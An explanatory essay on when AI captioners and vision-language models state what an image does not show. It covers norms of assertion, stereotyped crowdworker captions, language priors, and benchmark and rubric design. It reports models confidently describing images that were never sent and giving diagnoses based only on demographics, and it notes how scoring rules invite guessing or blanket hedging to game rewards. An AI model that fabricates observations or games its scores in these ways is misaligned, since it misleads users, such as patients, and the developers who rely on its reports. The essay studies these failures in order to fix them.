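Littlejohn and Dutant use normality to explain knowledge, and then define justification in terms of knowledge. They suggest that a person *knows* something when the way she formed her belief would make her wrong only in situations less normal than her own. On one of their options, she has justification for a claim if it is sufficiently probable that she is in a position to know it. They note that this threshold could depend on how bad different mistakes would be. The cost rule would then still apply, with *p* as the probability of knowing rather than of being right. The ticket holder is 99.9999% likely to be right but has almost no chance of knowing, so she should not say "it lost". The same applies to "nurse" when it rests on a base rate alone.

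In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* (2025), Smith asks what we may believe when someone is about to flip 100 fair coins. The chance that all of them land heads is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. But by the same reasoning as in the lottery case, that outcome would need no special explanation, so the normic theory seems to rule out believing outright that it won't happen. Many people would find that too strict. Smith thinks the puzzle has no obvious solution and that every theory of justification will have to deal with it.

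### What a speaker needs before asserting

The dispute so far has mostly been about belief, but describers have to decide what to say. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the *knowledge norm* of assertion, under which a speaker should assert something only if she knows it. This norm explains why a lottery ticket holder shouldn't say that her ticket lost, since she doesn't know that it did. It also explains why "it lost, but I don't know that it did" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true.

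The knowledge norm is demanding because nobody can know something false. A describer who sensibly writes "he is standing" about a man sitting on a high stool has broken it, and a supporter of the norm would have to excuse her. Under the *justification norm*, which requires only proper grounds, she has done nothing wrong. This norm fits the distinction between warrant and truth better, but it leaves open whether a high probability counts as proper grounds. The *belief norm* requires only that the speaker believe what she says. It is much too weak a standard for descriptions, since someone can sincerely believe that a memo shifts blame without good reason.

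Language models tend to predict that speakers will follow the belief norm. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models how likely a woman called Robin was to make various statements in different situations. In one, she has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. All but one of the models clearly treated "it is not safe" as something she could say, despite her evidence, and most of them fitted the belief norm better than the justification norm. Predicting what Robin would say is different from choosing words for a caption. Still, learning from human text how people speak does not by itself teach a model to require evidence for its own claims.

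### From a group to a person

Some philosophers think that morality affects how much evidence a belief needs when it rests on a base rate about people. They call this *moral encroachment*. In the cost rule, *c* affects only whether to speak, but on this view *c* also affects whether the belief is justified.

Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* discusses several cases that supporters of moral encroachment use. In one, a consultant visits a firm where almost every female employee is an administrative assistant, sees a woman in the corridor, and concludes that she is one. In a real case, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Almost all the attendants were black, and few members were. Franklin told her that the attendants were all in uniform, so she had also overlooked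 visible evidence that he was not one of them.

Renee Bolinger, a supporter of encroachment, argues in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (2020) that such inferences expose members of the group to a disproportionate risk of mistakes. A model that calls every woman in scrubs a nurse is right 95% of the time, but it is wrong about every woman who is a doctor. The average doesn't show who bears the errors, and a widely used model would repeat them across many captions. According to Gardiner, Bolinger does allow inferences from "permissible signals" such as an attendant's uniform. Scrubs could be a permissible signal that someone works in health care, but being a woman is not a permissible signal of being a nurse.

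Gardiner thinks the fault in these cases can be explained without moral encroachment. Suppose 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one bird has died. The evidence supports "probably a yellow bird died" but not "a yellow bird died", even though nobody's dignity is at stake. The consultant likewise went beyond his evidence, but about a person, and moral considerations only make this worse.

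She also argues that encroachment has strange results. We are permitted to believe that a randomly chosen person probably has brown eyes. Brown-eyed people are overrepresented in prisons, so the same belief about a random prisoner has better support. But imprisonment raises the moral stakes, so encroachment could forbid the better-supported belief while allowing the weaker one. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) make a more general case in *Morality Does Not Encroach*. They derive from structural principles about belief and justification that moral and epistemic demands cannot be in complete harmony. This result weakens one of the main reasons for accepting encroachment.

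For a describer, much of this disagreement makes no practical difference. Gardiner and her opponents all object to the flat "she is an administrative assistant", and the harm a mistake could do matters when deciding what to publish, whether or not it matters when deciding what to believe. They disagree more about hedging. The aviary suggests that "probably" repairs the statement, but Sarah Moss, another supporter of encroachment, holds that even a belief about what is probable can wrong someone if it ignores how she might differ from others in her group. The caption "a woman, probably a nurse" is honest about the odds but could still annoy the woman if she is a surgeon. "A woman in scrubs" avoids this problem and leaves out very little information.

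### Whether a model asserts anything

The norms of assertion would not apply to models if models could not assert. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, describes an influential view on which asserting something means committing oneself to its truth, and it is unclear what commitment a model could make. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think a model that has only had its initial training on text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness, or for staying close to a source, may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still does not assert because nobody can sanction it.

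Others are less strict. In *Chatting with Bots* (2026), the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne treat chatbots as "proto-assertors". In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, a talk for the research group ArgLab, Marsili argues that model outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people have conflicting intuitions about whether chatbots make assertions.

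Butlin and Viebahn also note that people can use a model to make *proxy assertions* on their own behalf. A newspaper that prints a machine-written caption is asserting it, and readers can complain to the paper and demand a correction. The norms then apply to the newspaper, whether or not they also apply to the model. A blind person who asks an app about a photograph may have no one to hold to account except perhaps the company behind the app.

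A reader can still learn something from the model's answer. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the suggestion that a model's "quasi-assertions" could pass on information much as human assertions do, without any belief or intention behind them. This may depend on whether the right kind of internal state reliably causes the sentence. Suppose a model describes a woman in scrubs as a nurse. If it wrote "nurse" because of her badge, it would have written "doctor" if the badge had read "doctor", so the reader learns something about this woman. But if it wrote "nurse" because most women in scrubs are nurses, it would have written the same about a surgeon.

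## How models come to state what they did not observe

A model that writes "nurse" under every picture of a woman in scrubs may have learned this from people. Models learn to describe images partly from captions that people wrote, and people often include details that the picture doesn't show.

### The boss and the worker

Flickr30K is a collection of over 30,000 photographs that researchers have long used to train and test captioning systems. Each photograph has five captions written by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Because the workers had no background information about the photographs, researchers assumed they would describe only what was visible. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) examined part of the collection and found many captions that described more than that.

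One photograph shows a blond young woman and a bald man with crossed arms, standing indoors and looking at each other. One worker wrote roughly that. Two others called the man her boss and had him scolding or criticising her. Another wrote that a manager was talking to an employee about job performance, and the last that employees were talking about work. Van Miltenburg sorted additions like these into six categories:

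| Category | In the photograph | In a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A man and a woman facing each other | They are discussing job performance |
| Ethnicity | Dark-skinned people, not necessarily in the USA | They are African-American |
| Event | People sitting in a gym | They are watching a game |
| Goal | A man fastening a climbing harness | He wants to have some fun |
| Relation | Older people with children around them | They are the parents |
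| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop | He is a graphics designer |

He calls all of these unwarranted because they go beyond what the image alone can show. If general knowledge is also allowed, some seem better supported than others. People sitting in a gym may well be watching a game, but crossed arms are weak evidence that a man is somebody's boss. He didn't count how often workers made such inferences, so we know they are easy to find but not how common they are.

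Training on these captions pushes a model to give the workers' words a high probability when it receives a similar picture. The captions don't mark which words came from the picture and which came from the worker's expectations. One worker's odd guess does little harm if the other four captions outweigh it. But a stereotype that most workers share will appear in most of the captions, and van Miltenburg worries about this consistency.

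The stereotypes also appear in languages other than English. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, Dutch and German captions of the same 1,014 photographs. Workers in all three languages described an older woman in one picture as the grandmother, and Dutch and German workers often assumed that a woman with an infant was its mother. One German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians, but four other captions can outweigh a guess like that.

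Sometimes a worker had good grounds for a caption that went beyond the picture. One photograph shows a man by a pond in Paris. A Dutch worker, who presumably knew the place, correctly named the Tuileries, while an American worker thought of the Washington Monument. A model that learns from the Dutch caption gets the name but not necessarily the knowledge behind it, and may learn to name a famous park when a picture shows a pond and a monument.

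The workers speculated even though their instructions told them not to. In *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, van Miltenburg (2020) attributes this to the lack of context, since interpreting an isolated picture often means filling in what is missing. The workers also didn't know what the captions were for. Money may have played a part too. The Dutch workers earned five cents a picture, and van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that workers look for something to mention because a very general description might be rejected.

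Faces seem to invite speculation too. For *Face2Text*, Gatt, Tanti and colleagues (2018) collected 1,400 descriptions of 400 close-up photographs of faces, giving few instructions so that the answers would vary. One volunteer described a serious-looking man as struggling with an administrative problem, and another wrote only "criminal". Annotators who checked a subset found inferred elements in 46% of the descriptions, but they had trouble agreeing on what counted as an inference. Their agreement score was 0.48 on this question, where 1 is perfect, and at least 0.71 on all the others. Some considered age an inference, while others considered it a physical feature. Caption writers told to leave out inferences would run into the same difficulty.

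*The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, the 2022 dataset of inferences from images, instead collects inferences openly. Each worker marked a region of an image, wrote down what was there (the clue) and what it suggested (the inference), and rated their own confidence. For example, wet pavement is a clue that it has rained recently. The dataset has 363,000 such pairs for 103,000 images, and the workers rated 31% of their inferences as definitely true, 51% as likely and 18% as possible. In this format, the man's crossed arms would be the clue, "he is her boss" the inference, and "possible" the rating, and a model could learn all three together.

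The format doesn't ensure that the inferences are sound. A worker who is sure that bald men with crossed arms are bosses can write "definitely". Other workers accepted 97.5% of a sample of 17,000 pairs, but they were judging whether the pairs were reasonable, and people who share a stereotype will find inferences based on it reasonable.

Leading models now learn from huge collections of text and images from the web, and Flickr30K's 30,000 photographs would be a very small share of that data. So the dataset is better evidence of how people write captions than of where a particular model got a particular phrase.

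### What the image adds to the words

A model writes a description one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the image and the text so far. Some words tend to follow others whatever the image shows, and researchers call this tendency a *language prior*.

Suppose a model has written "The woman in scrubs is a", and only "nurse" and "doctor" can come next. From the text alone, it favours "nurse" by 19 to 1, or 95%. Her badge is blurred but looks more like "Doctor", which favours "doctor" by 10 to 1. The combined odds are 19 to 10 for "nurse", or about 66%. A sharp badge might favour "doctor" by 1,000 to 1, which would lower "nurse" to 2%. If the badge has flipped over, the image favours neither word and "nurse" stays at 95%.

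A model that always picks the most probable word therefore writes "nurse" both when the badge is blurred and when it is hidden. The reader sees the same unqualified word as if the badge had clearly read "Registered Nurse". The model then bases its next words partly on "nurse", so it is more likely to describe the woman as giving out medication than as making a diagnosis.

This is a simplification, because neural networks don't multiply odds as a separate step. Background expectations are legitimate in themselves, since every default relies on them. They cause trouble when the image gets too little weight, or when the expectation is wrong because people don't mention things as often as they occur. Of the 606 babies that van Miltenburg classified as white, Asian or black in Flickr30K, 504 were white. But workers mentioned ethnicity for only 12 of the babies, 7 of whom were Asian or black, so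 estimating the proportions from the captions alone would give a badly wrong result.

### Black, swapped and unusual images

Researchers can isolate the prior by taking the image away. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) asked Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a small open model, whether a photograph supported a statement, contradicted it, or did neither. They then replaced every photograph with a plain black image, so the right answer was always "neither". The model answered that the black image supported the statement 84% or 90% of the time, depending on the order of the options in the prompt. When asked to explain its answers, it described two people in basketball jerseys, or someone washing dishes at a sink.

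The model also often agreed when it had the real photographs, so these rates should be compared with that baseline. With one order of options, blacking out the images raised the share of "supports" answers from 57% to 84%. With the other order, the share rose only from 83% to 90%, so most of that 90% reflects a general tendency to agree. That tendency is a weaker explanation for the jerseys and sinks the model invented.

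A black image contains no evidence that could conflict with the prior. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow the image or the prior when the two do conflict, with 4,500 questions about unusual but possible scenes. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. Asked what the boy wrote, most mainstream models answer 114. Ma and colleagues first asked a model each question without the picture, to get its answer from the prior alone. They then added the picture and counted how often the model gave the same answer, leaving out questions it had already got right.

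| Model | Kept its original wrong answer | Correct with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 66% |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open) | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (open) | 63% | 29% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B (open) | 72% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 was wrong 30% of the time, and in nearly nine out of ten of those cases it gave the answer it had expected before it got the picture. Each question had four options, so a model that had only misread the picture would often have chosen one of the other two wrong answers.

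For open models, whose probabilities are accessible, Ma and colleagues also measured how much the picture changed the odds of the right answer, much as in the badge example. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the picture multiplied the odds by about 17 in the weakest model and by several hundred thousand in the strongest. Their figures mostly suggest that larger models rely less on priors, though they still do so, whereas Ma and colleagues conclude that reliance on priors does not improve with scale. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, it falls steadily from 63% at 3 billion parameters (a measure of size) to 37% at 72 billion. More reasoning doesn't seem to help, at least in the small open model they tried it on. Qwen3-VL-8B kept its original answer 48% of the time when asked to think step by step, compared with 43% otherwise.

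A third approach keeps the image and changes the question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new questions for each of 540 images that already had one. Gemini wrote the hardest set from the image alone, so that the wording would give few clues to the answer. All eleven models did worse on this set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 65% to 32%, and Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model, fell from 50% to 10%.

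The new questions were also harder, and human reviewers had to correct the reference answers to 43% of them, so the drop can't be read as the share of correct answers that had come from the wording. Singla and colleagues ran a better check by withholding the images from six smaller open models. Accuracy on the original questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%, so these models had been getting most of their correct answers from the images.

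Other tests leave much more room for guessing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models six well-known benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, since one benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions and others are multiple choice. But on MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the questions correctly without the images and 76% with them, while guessing among four options would score only 25%. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading models, and it outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average. Evidently, a system trained to produce right answers can learn from such questions to answer without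 the image.

The most direct test is to swap the image and see whether the answer changes. In the badge example, this means asking whether the model would have written "doctor" if the badge had read "doctor". In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they substituted an X-ray with the opposite right answer, four of the systems that did use the image repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. Another system answered "yes" whatever the image was.

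### Diagnoses without an image

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them with no image attached to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the non-existent image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Their descriptions included details such as car number plates and expiry dates. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it diagnosed disease far more often than it answered "normal", and heart attacks and skin cancer were among the most common diagnoses.

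*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) suggests that such answers may come from correlations in hospital data. In that data, certain phrasings of a question almost always go with the answer "yes", and a patient's demographics can predict a diagnosis in the same way.

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this by telling three leading models who the patient was and nothing else. A typical prompt stated that one image was attached, continued "I am a 65-year-old white man", and asked for a description of "my skin mole" and a final diagnosis. There was no image. Vohra varied the patient's age, sex and race, used three types of image, and repeated each prompt 100 times per model. The models filled in a form with a field for the diagnosis, which they could leave empty. The table gives the most frequent diagnosis for some of the prompts:

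| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin mole, no patient details | None | Harmless mole, 16% | Harmless mole, 2% |
| Skin mole, white man, 65 | Melanoma, 94% | Melanoma, 40% | None |
| Skin mole, Black man, 65 | None | Seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), 58% | None |
| Chest X-ray, white man, 32 | None | Collapsed lung, 54% | None |
| Chest X-ray, Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease), 43% | Sarcoidosis, 77% | None |

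The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave some diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type, while Gemini almost always declined. Claude declined every time for 30 of the combinations. It gave melanoma answers when Vohra wrote "skin mole" but declined all 100 times when he wrote "skin lesion" instead, a change that did not alter GPT-5.4's most frequent diagnosis. Claude described one sarcoidosis diagnosis as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern".

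Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. Vohra therefore leaves open whether the models had learned a prejudice or accurate rates of disease. Accurate rates could explain why the answers change with the patient, but they would at best support a remark about risk. They can't justify a diagnosis of melanoma in 94 out of 100 cases, because most moles are harmless, including those of older white men.

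In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that there was no image but still named the disease in the diagnosis field. The explanation would probably alert a doctor who read it, but a program that collected only the diagnoses would record a melanoma. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result on 60 questions from an Italian medical exam. When given a blank image in place of the real one, the model pointed out the blank on 35 questions but declined to answer only 4 to 6. Unlike Vohra's prompts, the exam's written case histories sometimes supported a diagnosis without the image, so some of those answers may have been warranted.

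### Why guessing pays

Language priors explain which detail a model adds, but not why it adds one instead of answering that it can't tell. Kalai and colleagues, who tried to get Adam Kalai's birthday from DeepSeek-V3, argue in their 2025 paper that training and testing discourage that answer.

The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a vast amount of text. They ask what happens even if this text contains no errors. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

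error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those in its training text. Both corrections tend to be small, because erroneous statements can far outnumber valid ones (each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones) and pretraining tends to keep *δ* low. So a pretrained model has to produce many false statements where true and false ones are hard to tell apart. Birthdays follow no pattern, and if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It rarely gets capital cities wrong, because they appear in the text many times.

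The same contrast applies to descriptions. A model can learn from many examples that people on street corners mostly stand, but it cannot work out a stranger's name from such patterns any more than it can a birthday.

Later stages of training can correct much of this, but the second part of the argument is that the usual tests discourage the correction. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Because mistakes carry no penalty, the threshold for making a flat statement drops to zero, and the model should always guess. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, which can rank a model that guesses above a more careful one. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but over three-quarters of its answers were wrong, and GPT-5-mini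 made far fewer mistakes.

Under the same rule, a penalty of three points for a wrong answer raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of nine raises it to 90%. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose that tests state the penalty in the question so that a model can adapt to it. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy reduced both mistakes and accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. With stated penalties, it improved the score every time.

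The same experiment shows that stating the rules is not enough. Kalai and colleagues found that, without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

Some commentators accept the argument but think it is less new than it looks. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* considers the guessing incentive a familiar idea, and sees only the claim that different training and tests could fix it as new. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* is more interested in why models sometimes don't guess, given that training rewarded lucky guesses and did not penalize bad ones. Its answer is that companies later train models to guess less, until the rate is acceptable.

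*Mirage* reports a result that is harder for the theory to explain. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. It did worse than when they sent the same question without comment and it answered as if it had the image. This happened in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, and the opposite happened in only five. If the model were making its best guess both times, the instruction should have made little difference. The incentive to guess may explain why a model answers at all, but not why it describes an image that isn't there. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in training on images, which does little to make a model use an image when it can reach the right answer without it.

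Like test scores, human ratings encourage models to state what they did not observe. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that developers train models on these ratings, and that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Rewards for detailed captions can have the same effect.

The best evidence for the incentive account comes from experiments that change the reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that treated an admission of uncertainty as no worse than a correct answer. The paper reports that the model then declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a factual quiz, and that its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. It mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, and it kept answering others even though declining everything was the safest way to earn the reward. *Rewarding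 Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could cut wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Some leading models have already learned to abstain in certain settings, beyond the guesses about people that developers train them to refuse. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 made-up species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA". Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, invented an answer for 92% of the species, GPT-5 for only 2.5%. Yet in *Mirage*, GPT-5 was among the models that readily described images nobody had sent. The microbe prompt explicitly allowed models to abstain, whereas the questions in *Mirage* presupposed an image. A request to describe a photograph usually does too.

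## Where tests of image captions draw the line

A photograph shows a man in a tall white hat and an apron at a restaurant stove, and a model's caption describes him as a chef. When developers train or test the model, the word "chef" may add a point to the score, subtract one or have no effect, depending on a few lines of scoring instructions. Developers usually give these instructions to another language model, which judges the caption. Instructions published in 2026 differ on how to score "chef" and many other inferences.

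### From a caption to a score

A common procedure starts by splitting the caption into atomic claims. "A man in a white hat is holding a pan" becomes four claims: there is a man, he is wearing a hat, the hat is white, and he is holding a pan. The judge checks each claim against the image, and the share that passes is the caption's *precision*:

precision = claims that pass / all claims

If eight of ten claims pass, precision is 80%, and the other 20% is one possible hallucination rate. Both figures depend on how finely the judge splits the caption into claims. Suppose the caption goes on, "He is the girl's father", and this claim fails. Half the caption is wrong if each sentence counts as one claim, but only a fifth is wrong if the judge splits it into smaller claims.

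A very short caption can also score well on precision alone. "There is a man" would score 100% for any picture that shows one. Many tests therefore add *recall*, the share of a reference caption's content that the model's caption covers. A person or a strong model writes the reference caption for the same picture.

### Pointing to a thing or to evidence for it

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, trains small open models to write captions using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and becomes more likely to give the kind that scores well. The model writes eight captions for each picture, and GPT-4o-mini splits them into claims and judges each one. A claim passes if it is true of the image and a person could physically point to what it describes. Objects, visible attributes, positions and legible text can pass, but emotions, relationships,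 intentions and judgements fail, and the instructions list "happy" and "family" among the failures.

This rule was mainly meant to remove empty commentary. When Ye and colleagues left out the pointing requirement, the model learned to pad its captions. It wrote that three stone blocks on a white surface created "a sense of balance and harmony", which is hard to call false. With the requirement, it described the blocks one by one, although it still called them "ancient artifacts". The rule treats "family" like "balance and harmony", even though a picture can contain good evidence that people are a family.

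Ye and colleagues use a looser rule and a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, to evaluate finished captions. A claim can also pass if a person could point to visible evidence that justifies it, given ordinary knowledge of the world. Puddles and reflections justify "the road is wet". A chef's hat, an apron and a kitchen justify "the man is likely a chef". "The person feels proud" and "this is a reunion" still fail, as does "they are a family" unless the evidence is unusually strong. The instructions exclude "mind-reading, storytelling, symbolism, or weak social speculation".

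This is close to requiring warrant, because the judge has to find a clue in the picture and use general knowledge to connect it to the claim. The instructions also require the claim to be "actually true for this image", but the judge has little way to check whether an inference is true. It has the picture and a reference caption, which are unlikely to distinguish a chef from an actor in a chef's costume. A warranted but false claim will therefore usually pass.

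In the examples, "the man is likely a chef" contains a hedge, but "the person is a bride" is accepted without one, so a judge has to guess whether "he is a chef" needs better evidence than the hedged version.

Training thus discourages the word "chef" even though the test allows it. Leaving the word out does not lower the model's precision on the test. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their training may under-reward plausible inferences supported by world knowledge, and that such inferences can survive only indirectly, through recall.

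### How much precision counts

The training reward combines precision with recall and the quality of the language, which the judge rates for clarity, fluency and coherence. Before a final rescaling, each of the eight captions gets the score

0.1 × (*P* − *μ<sub>P</sub>*)/*σ<sub>P</sub>* + 0.3 × (*R* − *μ<sub>R</sub>*)/*σ<sub>R</sub>* + 0.3 × (*L* − *μ<sub>L</sub>*)/*σ<sub>L</sub>*

where *P*, *R* and *L* are its precision, recall and language quality, and each *μ* and *σ* is the average and standard deviation over the eight captions. A caption does well by beating the model's other attempts at the same picture.

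Ye and colleagues varied the weight on precision and kept the other two weights at 0.3. They report results on three benchmarks for a model with 3 billion parameters. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well another model can answer questions about the picture from the caption alone, and CapArena has a judge choose the better of two captions. The table shows how much each score changed from its value before training.

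| Weight on precision | DCScore (from 43.3) | CaptionQA (from 70.0) | CapArena (from −34.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.1 | +3.6 | +20.2 |
| 0.1 | +7.5 | +5.0 | +30.2 |
| 0.2 | +9.5 | +4.9 | +28.2 |
| 0.3 | +8.7 | +5.0 | +22.0 |
| 0.4 | +8.8 | +5.3 | +24.0 |

With no weight on precision, the captions became more useful and did better with the judge, but DCScore fell below its starting point. A weight of 0.1 produced most of the improvement in DCScore. Higher weights added at most two more points, and the captions did worse with the judge. None of the three benchmarks counts well-supported inferences separately, so the table doesn't show how many of them the model stopped making.

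The formula suggests which inferences would survive. Suppose eight of a caption's ten claims pass, and the model adds an eleventh, "they are a family", which fails. Precision falls from 80% to 73%, which at a weight of 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.007 before the division by *σ*. If the reference caption has 20 claims and one of them is that the people are a family, recall rises by five percentage points, which adds 0.015 before the division. The addition then raises the total score, unless precision varies much less than recall among the eight captions. If the reference doesn't mention a family, the addition only lowers the score.

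GPT-5-mini wrote the references, and the recall step matches captions to them without checking the references against the picture. The model can therefore raise its recall by making the same inferences as GPT-5-mini, whether or not the picture supports them.

For evaluation, Ye and colleagues combine the three measures in a harmonic mean, 3/(1/*P* + 1/*R* + 1/*L*), which a single low value pulls down sharply. A very cautious caption with 90% precision, 90% language quality and 30% recall scores 54%, although the ordinary average is 70%. During training, they withhold the language reward from captions less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. Without a length rule, the captions became 38% shorter than before training, possibly because the model made fewer mistakes by including less.

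### Plausible but impossible to verify

Many inferences are plausible, but the picture neither confirms nor contradicts them. Suppose a girl of about ten is next to the man at the stove, and the caption calls her his daughter. Other researchers handle such claims in at least four ways.

In SHEEP, a dataset of annotated answers by Mickus and colleagues, factual claims that the image can't verify count as hallucinations. They also used the model Gemma 3 as a judge, but the opening of its instructions defines a hallucination as text that *contradicts* the image. The word "daughter" is an error under the annotators' definition and arguably not under the judge's. On answers by five models, the judge's verdict matched at least one of the three annotators' only 46–57% of the time, depending on which model answered. The judge also had to name the type of error, so the difference in definitions explains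 at most part of the disagreement.

A second approach is to count such claims as small errors. Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, had a judge rank captions by five systems without knowing which system wrote which. The judge gives each caption up to ten points for accuracy, completeness and clarity, plus a hallucination score from 0 to 10, and combines them:

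total = (accuracy + completeness + clarity)/3 − 1.5 × hallucination

The instructions call plausible but unverifiable claims "mild hallucination" and give them a score of 2 to 4. "Mild" is misleading, because such a claim lowers a caption with nines for everything else from 9 points to between 3 and 6. The same caption would lose one point if it instead left out something important and its completeness fell from 9 to 6.

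The same paper's main comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two captions, uses a more lenient rule. The judge must penalize "objects or elements absent from the image", and a family relationship is not obviously an object or an element. Ji and colleagues' own system came first on average under both sets of instructions, but two systems that differed mainly in how often they wrote "daughter" could easily swap ranks if the instructions changed.

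*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) takes a third approach and does not count a claim as a hallucination if the judge can't tell from the image whether it is true. It tests captions on 160 images for which people wrote references. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, lists the differences between the caption and the reference, then checks them against the image. One instruction could conflict with this approach, because it treats an added detail as false if it is "NOT visible in the image", and nobody can see that a girl is someone's daughter. But the judge is also told to treat uncertain cases as ambiguous, so "daughter" would normally not count as a hallucination.

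The fourth approach looks at the type of word. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, searched for stereotypes in captions by VinVL, a leading system at the time. They reasoned that a caption can mention something invisible only by drawing on extra information, which might come from a stereotype. Their software therefore flags concepts that a picture cannot show. For adjectives about people, these include mood, occupation, relationship and attractiveness, categories they took from work on Flickr30K captions. For verbs, they used a list of visible actions that includes lying down but not relaxing.

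The software also flagged words that were more specific than the labels people had given the image, and words for things that were not in the picture. It flagged at least one word in 65% of 17,360 captions. Invisible concepts made up 23% of the cases, overly specific words 9%, and absent things 68%. Wang and colleagues treat the 65% as an upper bound and a starting point for human review.

A word list is consistent, but it ignores the evidence in the individual picture. An occupation is judged the same way whether the man pictured is in a restaurant kitchen or on a beach. This works for collecting every possible stereotype for a person to review, but as a measure of fabrication it would count many warranted inferences as fabrications.

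### Free hedges and expensive ones

Mickus and colleagues exempt hedges such as "it looks like" because they consider hedging desirable. The exemption seems right for a single caption, but it would create a problem if developers trained a model on the score.

If a test ignores hedged claims, a model can minimize its errors by hedging everything, down to "there may be a man". An unhedged claim that is 60% likely to be right adds 0.4 errors on average, and one that is 95% likely to be right adds 0.05, while a hedged claim adds none. The model would get a perfect score, but its readers could no longer tell its guesses from its observations. Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance have the opposite effect and lead models to guess.

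SHEEP is less vulnerable to hedging, because it counts a false claim as wrong even if it is hedged. But a picture can't show that the man at the stove is not a widower or a former sailor, so a model could add "possibly a widower, perhaps a former sailor" without penalty. Mickus and colleagues built SHEEP to test programs that detect hallucinations, so nobody gains from such padding. It would become a problem if someone turned the rule into a reward.

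*ClaimDiff-RL* penalizes some hedges during training. Its judge treats a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite claim, so "possibly red" is wrong for a plainly red pan, but accepts the hedge if the image is unclear. This distinction is sensible because it makes the proper use of "possibly" depend on the evidence.

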